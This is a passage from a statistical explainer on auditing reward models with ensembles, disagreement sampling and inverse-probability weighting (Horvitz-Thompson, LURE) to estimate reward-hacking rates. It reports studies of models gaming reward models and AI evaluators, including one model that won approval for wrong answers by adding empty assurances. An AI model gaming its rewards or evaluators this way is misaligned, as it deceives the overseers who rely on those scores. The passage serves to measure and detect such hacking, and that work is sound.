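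The company needs no gold labels to choose this sample, and scoring 10,000 answers with five models costs little compared with the adviser's time. The method can also flag answers anywhere in the score range. If the reward model used in training rates an answer poorly and four others rate it highly, training may be discouraging good answers.

The company must first put the scores on a common scale. Because only differences between scores for the same question have meaning, two models can rank the answers identically and still appear to disagree by 5 points. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. A company with ready-made models could instead subtract each model's average score for a question from that model's scores for the individual answers.

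### Shared and individual errors

Reward models can also agree and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this by splitting each model's error on an answer into a shared part c, which is the same for every model, and an individual part u. Suppose that there are J models, that all these parts are independent, and that u has the same variance for every model. Measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Then

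variance of the ensemble mean's error = var(c) + var(u)/J

expected disagreement = var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it stays in the mean and doesn't affect disagreement. The individual parts make the scores differ but partly cancel in the mean. Disagreement therefore measures the kind of error that averaging already reduces.

In the earlier worked example, quality had a variance of 1 and the reward model's error had a variance of 0.25. Suppose 0.15 of that error variance is shared with other reward models and 0.10 is individual.

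| Models averaged | Variance of the mean's error | Average gap for best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Five models remove about a third of the gap, and any number of further models would remove little more.

If all the errors follow bell curves with the same spread on every answer, disagreement on an answer is independent of the ensemble mean's error. An ensemble mean of 3 then has an expected gap of 0.44 whether the five scores are identical or far apart, and auditing the answers with the most disagreement would reveal no more about the mean's errors than auditing at random. Disagreement helps predict the mean's error only if both the individual errors and the mean's error are larger on some kinds of answer, such as unfamiliar ones.

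Disagreement is more useful when the company trains against one reward model and keeps the other four as checks. The table shows the expected gap for an answer that scores 3 on the reward model used in training.

| Average score from the other four | Expected gap |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.44 |
| 2.76 (the usual value) | 0.60 |
| 2.4 | 0.85 |
| 2.0 | 1.12 |

A low average score from the other four reward models suggests that the training model's individual error is large and positive. A high average suggests the opposite, but almost three-quarters of the usual gap remains even when the models agree completely.

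### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit applies to any calculation based only on the models' scores. Each score is the sum of the answer's true quality, the model's error and a constant for the question. If a quantity h varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the possible answers, adding it to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error changes the shared error by h. The scores stay the same, and so do the disagreements between models.

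For example, suppose all five reward models give long tax answers an extra point. Long answers might be a point better, or they might be no better and all five models overrate them. The scores would be the same either way, so the company cannot determine which is true from any statistic computed from them. It needs outside evidence, such as the adviser's labels, or an assumption about how errors arise.

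A modest uniform sample of gold labels can show how much error the models share. If the errors of two models have a correlation of 0.6, labelling 200 answers would estimate that correlation to within about 0.09. The labels must be accurate, because the company calculates each model's error by subtracting the same gold label, and a mistake in that label looks like an error that all the models share.

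Afrin and Shihab propose calculating the ensemble's error against each of two gold labels whose own errors are independent, then taking the covariance of the two results so that the labels' errors average out. In their simulation, the ensemble mean's error had a true variance of 0.625. The estimate from one noisy label rose as high as 1.63, while the estimate from two labels stayed at about 0.62. Labels with independent errors may be hard to find. When the researchers substituted two strong reward models from different families for the gold labels, the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

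### How much error can selection exploit?

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the ensemble mean overstates the answer it selects. The generator draws K candidates, and z₁ to z_K are the mean's errors on them. The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest of these. For any positive λ,

E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λz)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The first inequality holds because the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of all the exponentials. The second assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Setting λ to √(2 log K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

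expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K),

plus any constant error for the question, which doesn't affect the choice between its answers. The selected answer's quality also falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount on average.

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 doubles log K, which raises the bound by 41%. Averaging more models lowers v, but only as far as the variance of the shared error. With five models and 100 candidates in the worked example, the bound is 1.25, about three times the actual gap of 0.39. The bound is loose because it allows for the winner having the largest error of all the candidates, whereas much of a winner's score usually comes from quality.

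The bound can fail if errors have heavy tails. It also requires errors to keep averaging zero as the search adapts to earlier scores. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the chatbot towards answers that all the reward models overrate.

The researchers tested ensembles of up to five reward models from three families on 120 mathematics problems, choosing from 32 answers to each. On average, selecting with all five models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting with one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it reduced overstatement. They also tried other ways of combining the scores, including penalizing disagreement, but none clearly gave better answers than the simple mean. The test is weak evidence about stronger chatbots, since only 3% of the answers were correct.

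They also tried to certify a limit on the error using real data. The limit was valid but useless in all 855 cases, because it was no tighter than the limit already set by the range of possible scores. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### Early tests of choosing by disagreement

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used disagreement among three reward models to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. Each clip showed one or two seconds of an Atari game or a simulated robot, and the models learned to predict people's choices. For each batch of comparisons, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most.

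The researchers compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random, using simulated answers based on each task's true reward. They report that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) summarizes the same results as an improvement in about three-quarters of the tasks.

Gleave and Irving tried the method on language, using existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The system selected 4,096 comparisons for training, each time drawing 16 at random and choosing the one on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. Over five training runs, the reward models were no more accurate on new comparisons than models trained on randomly chosen ones. Two other selection methods did no better.

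A comparison can expose an error even if training on it barely improves the reward model, so this result doesn't settle whether disagreement is useful for finding errors. Gleave and Irving tested that more directly in a second experiment. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from that model, and measured how well disagreement predicted the size of the error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

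A correlation of 0.36 means that disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in error, but disagreement could still help an auditor somewhat. If disagreement and error size both followed bell curves, the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would have errors about 0.6 standard deviations larger than average.

Gleave and Irving suspect that disagreement worked poorly because all the reward models started from the same pretrained language model and so stayed too similar. The models in the games and robotics experiments did not have this common starting point. But Gleave and Irving tested only summarization, which also differs from those tasks in many other ways, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

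Afrin and Shihab trained a chatbot either on prompts where reward models disagreed or on random prompts, and repeated the comparison three times. Choosing prompts by disagreement led to higher scores from a separate reward model than random selection did, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but three comparisons are too few to distinguish a benefit from chance (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). The training labels came from the ensemble mean in both cases, so the experiment did not test the effect of using gold labels on the same prompts.

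### What ensembles fix

Ensembles have worked better as training rewards than as guides to which comparisons to label. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment with five reward models that differed only by random seed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. To select outputs or train the policy, the researchers used the average score, the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

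With best-of-12,500, ensembles of small reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented any decline in the gold score, but using the average did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced the decline and needed only a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final chatbot worse.

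Disagreement also grew during training. When the chatbot trained on the average score with clean labels, the variance among the five scores nearly tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5 times. It grew only about 20% with noisy labels when training penalized disagreement. A company that uses this penalty has therefore steered its chatbot away from many of the answers that a disagreement audit would flag. The remaining high-scoring errors are more likely to be shared by all the reward models.

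### What every model gets wrong

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, also varying the seed. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. The models' rankings also agreed less as reinforcement learning changed the answers.

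Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. On a summarization task, the summaries selected with these ensembles beat the starting model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

Training against even the more varied ensembles produced answers with obvious faults:

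- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers.

The separate reward models encouraged the same habits, so an audit of disagreement would probably miss them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it on examples far from their training data. Training the chatbot can push its answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The company can therefore use rising disagreement as a sign that the chatbot's answers have become unlike the reward models' training data, but not to identify the worst of those answers.

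### Do more varied models help?

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the gold reward on the starting model's answers, improvements in the proxy carry over to the gold reward. It uses this result to derive how quickly averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. Averaging brings the proxy closer to the gold reward only to the extent that the models' errors cancel, so the benefit depends on how different the models are.

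A common measure of this is the effective number of models, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the actual number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is the number of independent models whose average would be equally reliable. It can't exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, the average of even a thousand models is no more reliable than that of 2.5 independent ones.

Recent studies of AI judges have found effective numbers well below the panel size. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was worth 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.51 for a panel of ten. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labelling for online shops, estimates about 2.6 for a panel of 21.

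Using different model families helps somewhat, but the evidence is mixed. In SynthAVE, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across families. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors well. Two of its judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

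Unanimous verdicts can often be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. If the nine all chose the same wrong label on each of those 51 items, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Optimization can make the problem worse by steering the model toward errors that varied judges share. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics problems, using an evaluator model's confidence that an answer was correct as the reward. When the model judged its own answers, it eventually learned to get wrong answers approved by adding empty assurances, such as insisting that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators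 from different families made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

Showing the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer on 1% of training prompts, accuracy declined only slightly.

### Combining a high score with disagreement

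Disagreement seems to be most useful for choosing among high-scoring outputs. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for answers that the reward model under test scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They trained a language model to maximize R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the first model's score, R₂ is the second's, and λ is between 8 and 12. They also required R₁ to exceed the starting language model's average for the prompt.

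The heavy weight on the second score matters because two models can disagree about how good an answer is while both correctly rating it highly. In a test with a stronger reward model as the gold standard, the full method produced a clearly bad, overrated answer in 93% of attempts. The success rate fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the requirement of a high first score.

The researchers also tested three leading reward models. The table shows how often human judges confirmed that a reward model had preferred the worse of two answers. The comparison method was ordinary reinforcement learning against the same reward model, run for three times as long as the training that gave the best results.

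| Reward model tested | High first score, low second score | Prolonged ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

Each of the three reward models had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Most of these answers did not score highly on the other reward models, which is expected because the method searches for errors specific to one model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

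These success rates come from answers written to fool a reward model, so they don't show how well the rule would work on a chatbot's ordinary output. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on the starting model's ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the answers found by the search. Disagreement may therefore be informative only when it is extreme. However, part of the stronger correlation probably came from the second model's low scores, which are themselves evidence of poor quality.

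To apply the rule to the tax chatbot, the company would first label the high-scoring answers that the other reward models score much lower. Suppose, as before, that 100 of the 500 top-scoring answers are hacks, and that 60 of these score high only on the reward model used in training while 40 score high on all five. The other models give low scores to those 60 hacks and, by mistake, to 90 good answers. Labelling 100 of these 150 answers at random would find 40 hacks on average, twice as many as labelling 100 of the top 500 at random, but the results would need reweighting before they could be used to estimate the average gap.

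The other 350 answers still contain 40 hacks, so about one in nine is bad even though all five models give it a very high score. If the company had trained its chatbot against the average of the five models, those 40 hacks would have received higher rewards than the other 60, and more training would probably have made them more common. The company should therefore keep some of its labels for a random sample of the top-scoring answers on which the models agree, since only gold labels can reveal the errors there.

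## How does targeted auditing bias the estimate of the average gap?

In the last example, labelling 100 of the 150 high-scoring answers on which the reward models disagreed would reveal about 40 hacks. That 40% is a fair estimate of the hack rate among the 150 flagged answers, but the rate is 20% among the 500 top-scoring answers and 1% among all 10,000. A company that reported 40% as its chatbot's hack rate would overstate it by a factor of 40, even if its adviser had graded every answer correctly.

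### How large is the bias?

Let xᵢ be the gap of output i and pᵢ its inclusion probability, the chance that the audit selects it. On average the audit labels Σpᵢ outputs, and their gaps add up to Σpᵢxᵢ, so the plain mean of the audited gaps is about Σpᵢxᵢ / Σpᵢ. Subtracting the true average gap leaves

bias of the plain mean = Cov(p, x) / p̄,

where the covariance runs over the whole target population and p̄ is the average inclusion probability. The formula is exact if the company fixes the number of labels in advance.

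In a uniform audit, every output has the same inclusion probability p, so the bias is zero. In any other audit, the bias depends on whether the outputs more likely to be audited have larger gaps than the rest. Collecting more labels by doubling every inclusion probability doesn't reduce the bias, because it doubles both p̄ and the covariance between p and the gap, leaving their ratio unchanged.

In the normal model from earlier, an answer that scores u has an expected gap of 0.2u, and the average gap over all the starting chatbot's answers is zero. If the company draws 200 answers at random from the top-scoring 10%, it will find an average gap of about 0.39 with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.46, far above the true average of zero.

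Now suppose the company has 10,000 answers and labels 100 of the top 1,000 and 100 of the other 9,000. The gaps average 0.392 in the top group and −0.044 in the rest, so the plain mean of the 200 labeled gaps is 0.17. The formula gives the same figure, because the inclusion probabilities (0.1 and 0.011) average 0.02 across all the answers and their covariance with the gap is 0.0035.

Even a weak relationship between score and gap can cause a large bias. When the company labels only answers from the top 10%, the correlation between inclusion probability and gap is only 0.26, but the bias reaches 0.39 because the standard deviation of the inclusion probabilities is three times their average.

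Top-score audits usually overstate the average gap, since proxies tend to overrate the outputs they score highest. These audits understate the gap when the errors are outside the audited band, as in the earlier case where all 100 hacks scored just below it.

Disagreement audits can overestimate or underestimate the average gap. In the earlier example with five reward models, the average gap is 0.50 for the tenth of answers that the training reward model scores furthest above the average of the other four, and −0.50 for the tenth it scores furthest below. An audit of the answers with the largest differences in either direction would include both kinds equally and give the correct average of zero, but only because the errors in this example are symmetric.

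An audit that samples the answers reward models disagree about most can bias the estimate of the average gap in either direction. It overstates the gap if the models disagree most about unusual answers and tend to overrate them. It understates the gap when the models share the worst errors. Suppose the 500 top-scoring answers include 100 hacks, of which 60 cause disagreement among five reward models and 40 are rated highly by all five. If training against the models' average score eliminates the 60, a disagreement audit would find no hacks, although 40 of the remaining 440 answers (9%) are hacks.

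### Weighting each result by its inclusion probability

The standard correction comes from survey statistics, and its usual source is Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It divides each audited gap by that output's inclusion probability:

estimated average gap = (1/N) Σ xᵢ/pᵢ,

where N is the size of the target population and the sum covers only the audited outputs. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls 1/pᵢ the design weight. It is the number of outputs that each audited one stands for. In the split audit, each label from the top group stands for 10 answers and each label from the rest stands for 90. The top group contributes 100 × 10 × 0.392 = 392 and the rest contribute about −392, so the estimate is zero, as it should be.

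The method works because output i enters the audit with probability pᵢ and contributes xᵢ/pᵢ when it does, so its average contribution is xᵢ. Unlike the shrinkage corrections discussed earlier, the method doesn't need a correct model of how the errors are distributed or how quality varies with score.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. In the split audit, the weighted average has a standard error of 0.044, compared with 0.035 for a uniform audit of the same size. One hack found among the lower-scoring answers raises the estimated hack rate by 0.9 percentage points, while one found in the top group raises it by 0.1. But the split audit also gives the company 100 labels in the top group instead of about 20, which halves the standard error there. Choosing better inclusion probabilities can reduce the noise.

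If the company decides separately for each answer whether to audit it, the weights won't add up to exactly N. This matters for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score should add 5 to the average gap, but the estimate would rise by more or less than 5, depending on which answers the company audits. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N fixes this but introduces a very small bias.

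Weighting requires the company to know the true inclusion probabilities, including the effect of anything that happens after the draw. Suppose 5% of answers run to twenty pages and the reward model overrates them by 2 points, but the adviser skips half of the long answers in the sample without telling the company. Their true inclusion probability is then half of what the company recorded, so the estimated average gap is 0.05 points too low.

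An unbiased weighted estimate also requires accurate gold labels. If 1% of answers are hacks and the adviser mistakes another 1% for hacks, the weighted estimate will converge to 2%. More than half of the rewarded programs that failed Zhang's stricter tests were actually correct, so even a perfectly weighted audit using those tests would have reported about twice the true error rate.

### Why can't weights correct a "label the top k" rule?

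Some audits label only the 1,000 highest-scoring answers. The other 9,000 then have an inclusion probability of zero, and no audited answer represents them. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* that a weighted estimate is then off by exactly the ignored answers' contribution to the average gap, because it effectively treats each of their gaps as zero.

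In the normal model the bias is small, with an estimate of 0.039 instead of zero, because the ignored gaps happen to average close to zero. The company can't tell from its labels whether the gaps it ignored also average close to zero. If 50 of the 1,000 labelled answers are hacks, the hack rate among all 10,000 could be anything from 0.5% to 90.5%, depending on how many of the 9,000 unlabelled answers are hacks.

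To narrow that range, the company needs a model of the answers it didn't label. It could fit a line relating gap to score in the top 10% and extend it to lower scores. With 200 labels in the normal model, the resulting estimate of the average gap has a standard error of about 0.14, four times that of a uniform audit. Even that figure holds only if the line stays straight over the 90% of answers the company never checked.

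Farquhar and colleagues recommend making the selection rule partly random instead. The company can make an answer's probability of selection rise smoothly with its score, or it can usually follow the strict rule and otherwise pick an answer uniformly at random. If it picks 20 of its 200 labels at random, about 18 of them will come from the lower-scoring 90%. Each of those 18 labels has to represent about 500 answers, so the estimate is unbiased but very noisy.

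Tax authorities face the same choice because they want both to catch underpayment and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared several approaches on US Internal Revenue Service records for 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a method selected 600 of more than 10,000 tax returns to audit, then estimated the average underpayment across all the returns.

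| How the method chose returns | How it estimated the average | Underpaid tax found | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | Model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some random | Model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, favouring high predictions | Inverse-probability weights | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely at random | Random sample | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

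The weighted method found nearly as much unpaid tax as the strict rule and had almost no bias. But bias is only part of an estimate's error. Combining the last two columns gives a typical error of about 31% for the weighted method and 19% for the strict rule, so in a single year the strict rule's biased estimate was usually closer to the truth. The mixed method did best, at about 10%. Averaging weighted estimates over many audits makes them more accurate because their errors cancel, whereas a consistent bias remains.

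Henderson and colleagues still consider the model-based estimates unacceptable for many public agencies because the estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased. In the first two years, every method also chose all its audits at random, so the models had learned from ordinary returns before they had to predict them. A company following a strict top-score rule would lack this advantage.

### When is it safe to skip some outputs?

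A zero inclusion probability does not bias the estimate if the company already knows what the missing label would contribute. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses this fact in a method for training with a pass-or-fail verifier. Only an accepted response can be a hack, so rejected responses don't need to be audited.

Their method audits each accepted response with a known probability ρᵢ above zero, and computes

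ĥ = (1/n) Σ (1 − Cᵢ)sᵢ/ρᵢ.

The sum covers the audited responses, but n counts every response the model generated, including rejected ones. Cᵢ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is a hack, so only hacks contribute. The vector sᵢ is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, so moving the parameters a small step along sᵢ makes that response more likely. Dividing by ρᵢ makes up for the hacks that the audit missed, by the same cancellation as before. On average, ĥ equals the gradient of the overall probability of a hack, so training can move the parameters in the opposite direction to make hacks less likely. One variant of Li and colleagues' method also uses inverse-probability weights during training.

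Replacing sᵢ with 1 gives an estimate of the hack rate. For example, suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, the tests accept 400, and the company audits each accepted program with probability 0.25. If it finds 15 hacks, each counts as four, so the estimate is 60 hacks in 1,000 programs, or 6%.

That figure isn't necessarily the average gap, because auditing only accepted programs misses correct programs that the tests reject. With pass-or-fail scores, each of these has a gap of −1. If they make up 3% of all programs, the average gap is 6% − 3% = 3%. The two figures are equal if the verifier never rejects a correct response, as Moya and colleagues assume. The overly strict coding tests described earlier violate this assumption, so a company that uses them must audit some rejected programs to estimate the average gap.

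The company can't skip accepted responses in the same way. Moya and colleagues prove that the records the verifier produces during training look the same whether or not any accepted responses are hacks, so analyzing them can't replace the audits. They also warn that very small audit probabilities produce large weights, which can make a correction based on one small batch point in the wrong direction.

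### What if earlier labels decide what to check next?

An auditor who finds hacks among twenty-page answers will want to check more twenty-page answers. Choosing answers this way makes each answer's overall inclusion probability very hard to calculate, because it depends on the labels of other answers, including labels the company never collected. But the company does know the selection probabilities it used at each step.

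Farquhar and colleagues show how to use those probabilities. At step m, the company already knows the gaps of the m − 1 outputs it has labelled. It picks the next output with probability qₘ and finds a gap of xₘ. On average, xₘ/qₘ equals the total gap of all the outputs that were still unlabelled, so

aₘ = (1/N)(sum of the earlier gaps + xₘ/qₘ)

is an unbiased estimate of the average gap, whatever the earlier labels showed. Averaging these estimates over all M steps is also unbiased, but it gives too much weight to early labels, which reappear in every later estimate. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes this imbalance by combining the steps in different proportions:

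estimated average gap = (1/M) Σ vₘxₘ, where

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

At step m there are N − m + 1 unlabelled outputs. If the company chooses among them uniformly, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), the square bracket is zero and the label has a weight of 1. The weight is below 1 if the company was more likely to pick that output than under uniform choice, and above 1 if it was less likely to. If the company labels every output, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the true average.

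Suppose the company has 10,000 answers and will label 200. It starts by choosing the top tenth or the rest with equal probability, then picks an answer at random within that group. The first label gets a weight of 0.22 if it comes from the top tenth and 1.78 if it comes from the rest. After 50 labels, the company notices that long answers are often hacks, and gives 100 unlabelled long answers a combined 30% chance of supplying the next label. If the next label comes from one of these answers, its weight is only 0.05. With these weights, the company can keep targeting likely hacks without inflating its estimate of how common hacks are.

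Every unlabelled output must still have some chance of selection at each step. The company must also decide on M in advance, because the proof holds only if the proportions in which LURE combines the steps don't depend on the labels. So the guarantee doesn't apply if an auditor stops after finding the tenth hack.

Farquhar and colleagues tested LURE on a simple regression and on image classifiers, using sampling rules that favoured unusual or informative examples. The plain mean overestimated the models' average loss, while LURE was unbiased. In the regression, LURE's estimates were very noisy because the sampling rule poorly predicted which examples had large losses.

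LURE was developed mainly for choosing training data, but *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies it to evaluating a finished model, which is closer to an audit. Kossen and colleagues point out that labelling the examples a model is least certain about tends to overestimate its loss, especially if the model is overconfident. One of their image classifiers was so confident in some of its mistakes that the loss estimated from its own predictions was orders of magnitude too low. A sampling rule based on those predictions would almost never pick such images, and would give them very large weights when it did. They therefore set a minimum selection probability for every image.

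*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models and notes that a uniform sample is already unbiased, so LURE can improve on it only by being less noisy. A company that wants only the average gap therefore has no reason to use LURE unless it has a good idea of where the large gaps are. LURE is more useful to a company that is already searching for errors and wants a valid average from the same labels.

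*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) shows that a model of the unlabelled outputs can also improve the estimate without biasing it. In the tax example, the company would predict a gap of 0.2u for every answer and average the predictions over all 10,000. From each audited gap, it would then subtract the amount by which that answer's prediction exceeds the average prediction, and apply LURE to the results. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the subtracted amounts average zero over all the answers. Good predictions make the adjusted gaps vary less, so the estimate is more precise, while bad ones may make it noisier. The method also works when gaps can be negative.

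### Why can a trend over training mislead?

Companies often care more about whether the average gap is growing than about its size at one moment. Comparing audits of different checkpoints (saved versions of the model) cancels the bias only if the bias is the same at each checkpoint. The bias can change when the model changes, and it almost certainly changes when the audit rule does.

In the earlier example of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.5, training raises the chatbot's average score from 0 to 2.5 and its true average gap from 0 to 0.50. The table shows what unweighted audits would report.

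| Audit before training | Audit after training | Gap before | Gap after | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | Top 10% | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Scores above 1.43 | Scores above 1.43 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Uniform | Top 10% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top 10% | Uniform | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The mistake in the third row is the easiest to make, because the company appears to have kept its rule the same. A score of 1.43 marks the top tenth of the starting chatbot's answers, but 83% of the trained chatbot's answers exceed it. The top-score audit has therefore become almost a uniform one, and the resulting drop in bias hides most of the growth in the gap.

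Auditing the top 10% each time gives the right answer in this model only because the spread of scores and the relation between score and gap stay the same. An audit of hack rates can exaggerate a trend even when the sampling rule and the pattern of errors don't change. *Big data, big problems* (2021) works through a similar case for vaccination surveys, in which one group is both likelier to be vaccinated and likelier to respond, and shows that the survey's error grows in proportion to the true vaccination rate even though nobody's tendency to respond has changed. Suppose hacks are always five times as common in the top tenth of answers as in the rest, and half the labels always go to the top tenth. The plain mean is then always about 2.1 times the true hack rate. If the true rate rises from 1% to 5%, the audited rate rises from 2.1% to 10.7%, an increase of 8.6 percentage points instead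 of 4.

People also change audit rules in response to what they find. The United Kingdom's network for measuring black smoke, a form of air pollution, had more than 1,000 sites in the 1960s, of which only 35 were still operating by the mid-1990s. Zidek, Shaddick and Taylor (2014) report in *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* that the sites that closed had lower readings than those that stayed open, so the official averages understated how much the air had improved. If a company stops auditing payroll questions because the chatbot answers them well, its reported gap will likewise stay high even as the chatbot improves.

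Nobody had recorded inclusion probabilities for the smoke monitors, so Zidek and colleagues estimated them from how past readings had affected which sites stayed in the network. They then applied inverse-probability weights, which greatly reduced the estimated number of places exceeding pollution limits. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the model describes the way people chose the sites. A company can avoid having to estimate inclusion probabilities by recording them when it draws each sample, then using them to weight the results at every checkpoint. If it has lost those records, it can audit one checkpoint under both the old and new sampling rules to measure how much of a jump in the estimated average gap comes from the rule change, although that difference may not hold at other checkpoints.

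A small uniform sample from every checkpoint provides a further check. With 50 labels per checkpoint in the normal model, the estimated change in the average gap between two checkpoints would have a standard error of 0.10. That is precise enough to detect the rise of 0.50 in the example, but not a rise of 0.10.

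## How should a fixed number of gold labels be divided?

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias from any audit in which every output has a known chance of selection, so an auditor can choose the chances that make the best use of the labels. An auditor who wants a precise average will usually choose different chances from one who wants to find hacks.

### Size times spread

In stratified sampling, the auditor sorts all the outputs into groups called strata, for example ten bands of proxy score, and labels a random sample from each. To estimate the average gap over all the outputs, the auditor multiplies each stratum's average by its share of the outputs and adds up the results. If stratum h holds a share Wₕ of the outputs, its gaps have a standard deviation Sₕ, and the auditor labels nₕ of them, then

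variance of the estimate ≈ Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ,

provided each sample is a small part of its stratum.

One more label in stratum h lowers this variance by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². If the reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there lowers the variance, so the best division makes the reductions equal. That happens when nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ, the stratum's size times the spread of the gap within it. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper. If the spread is the same in every stratum, it reduces to proportional allocation, in which a stratum with a tenth of the outputs gets a tenth of the labels.

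The rule does not use the average gap within a stratum. If the reward model scored every answer in the top tenth exactly 2 points too high, a single label would measure the error there, and the company could use the rest elsewhere. Regressional Goodhart predicts a larger average gap among the top scorers. That larger average alone is not a reason to label more of them when estimating the overall average, but a larger spread in their gaps would be.

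### The same 100 labels under two kinds of error

In the normal model, the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.46 in the top tenth of scores and 0.49 in the rest. Neyman allocation therefore assigns nine of 100 labels to the top tenth, one fewer than proportional allocation would.

Suppose instead that the reward model is exactly right on 99% of answers and overrates the other 1% by 5 points, and that all the overrated answers are in the top tenth. The standard deviation of the gaps over all answers is still 0.5, and the average gap in the top tenth is similar, at 0.50 instead of 0.39. The table shows the standard error of the estimated average gap in each case.

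| How the company divides 100 labels | Normal errors | Rare errors of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform audit | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 in the top tenth, 90 in the rest | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| 50 in the top tenth, 50 in the rest | 0.062 | 0.021 |

Putting half the labels in the top tenth is wasteful when errors are normally distributed, because a uniform audit would be as precise with 65 labels. But if errors are rare, a uniform audit would need about 550 labels to match that split. The results differ because, with rare errors, the gaps have a spread of 1.5 within the top tenth and don't vary at all in the other nine tenths.

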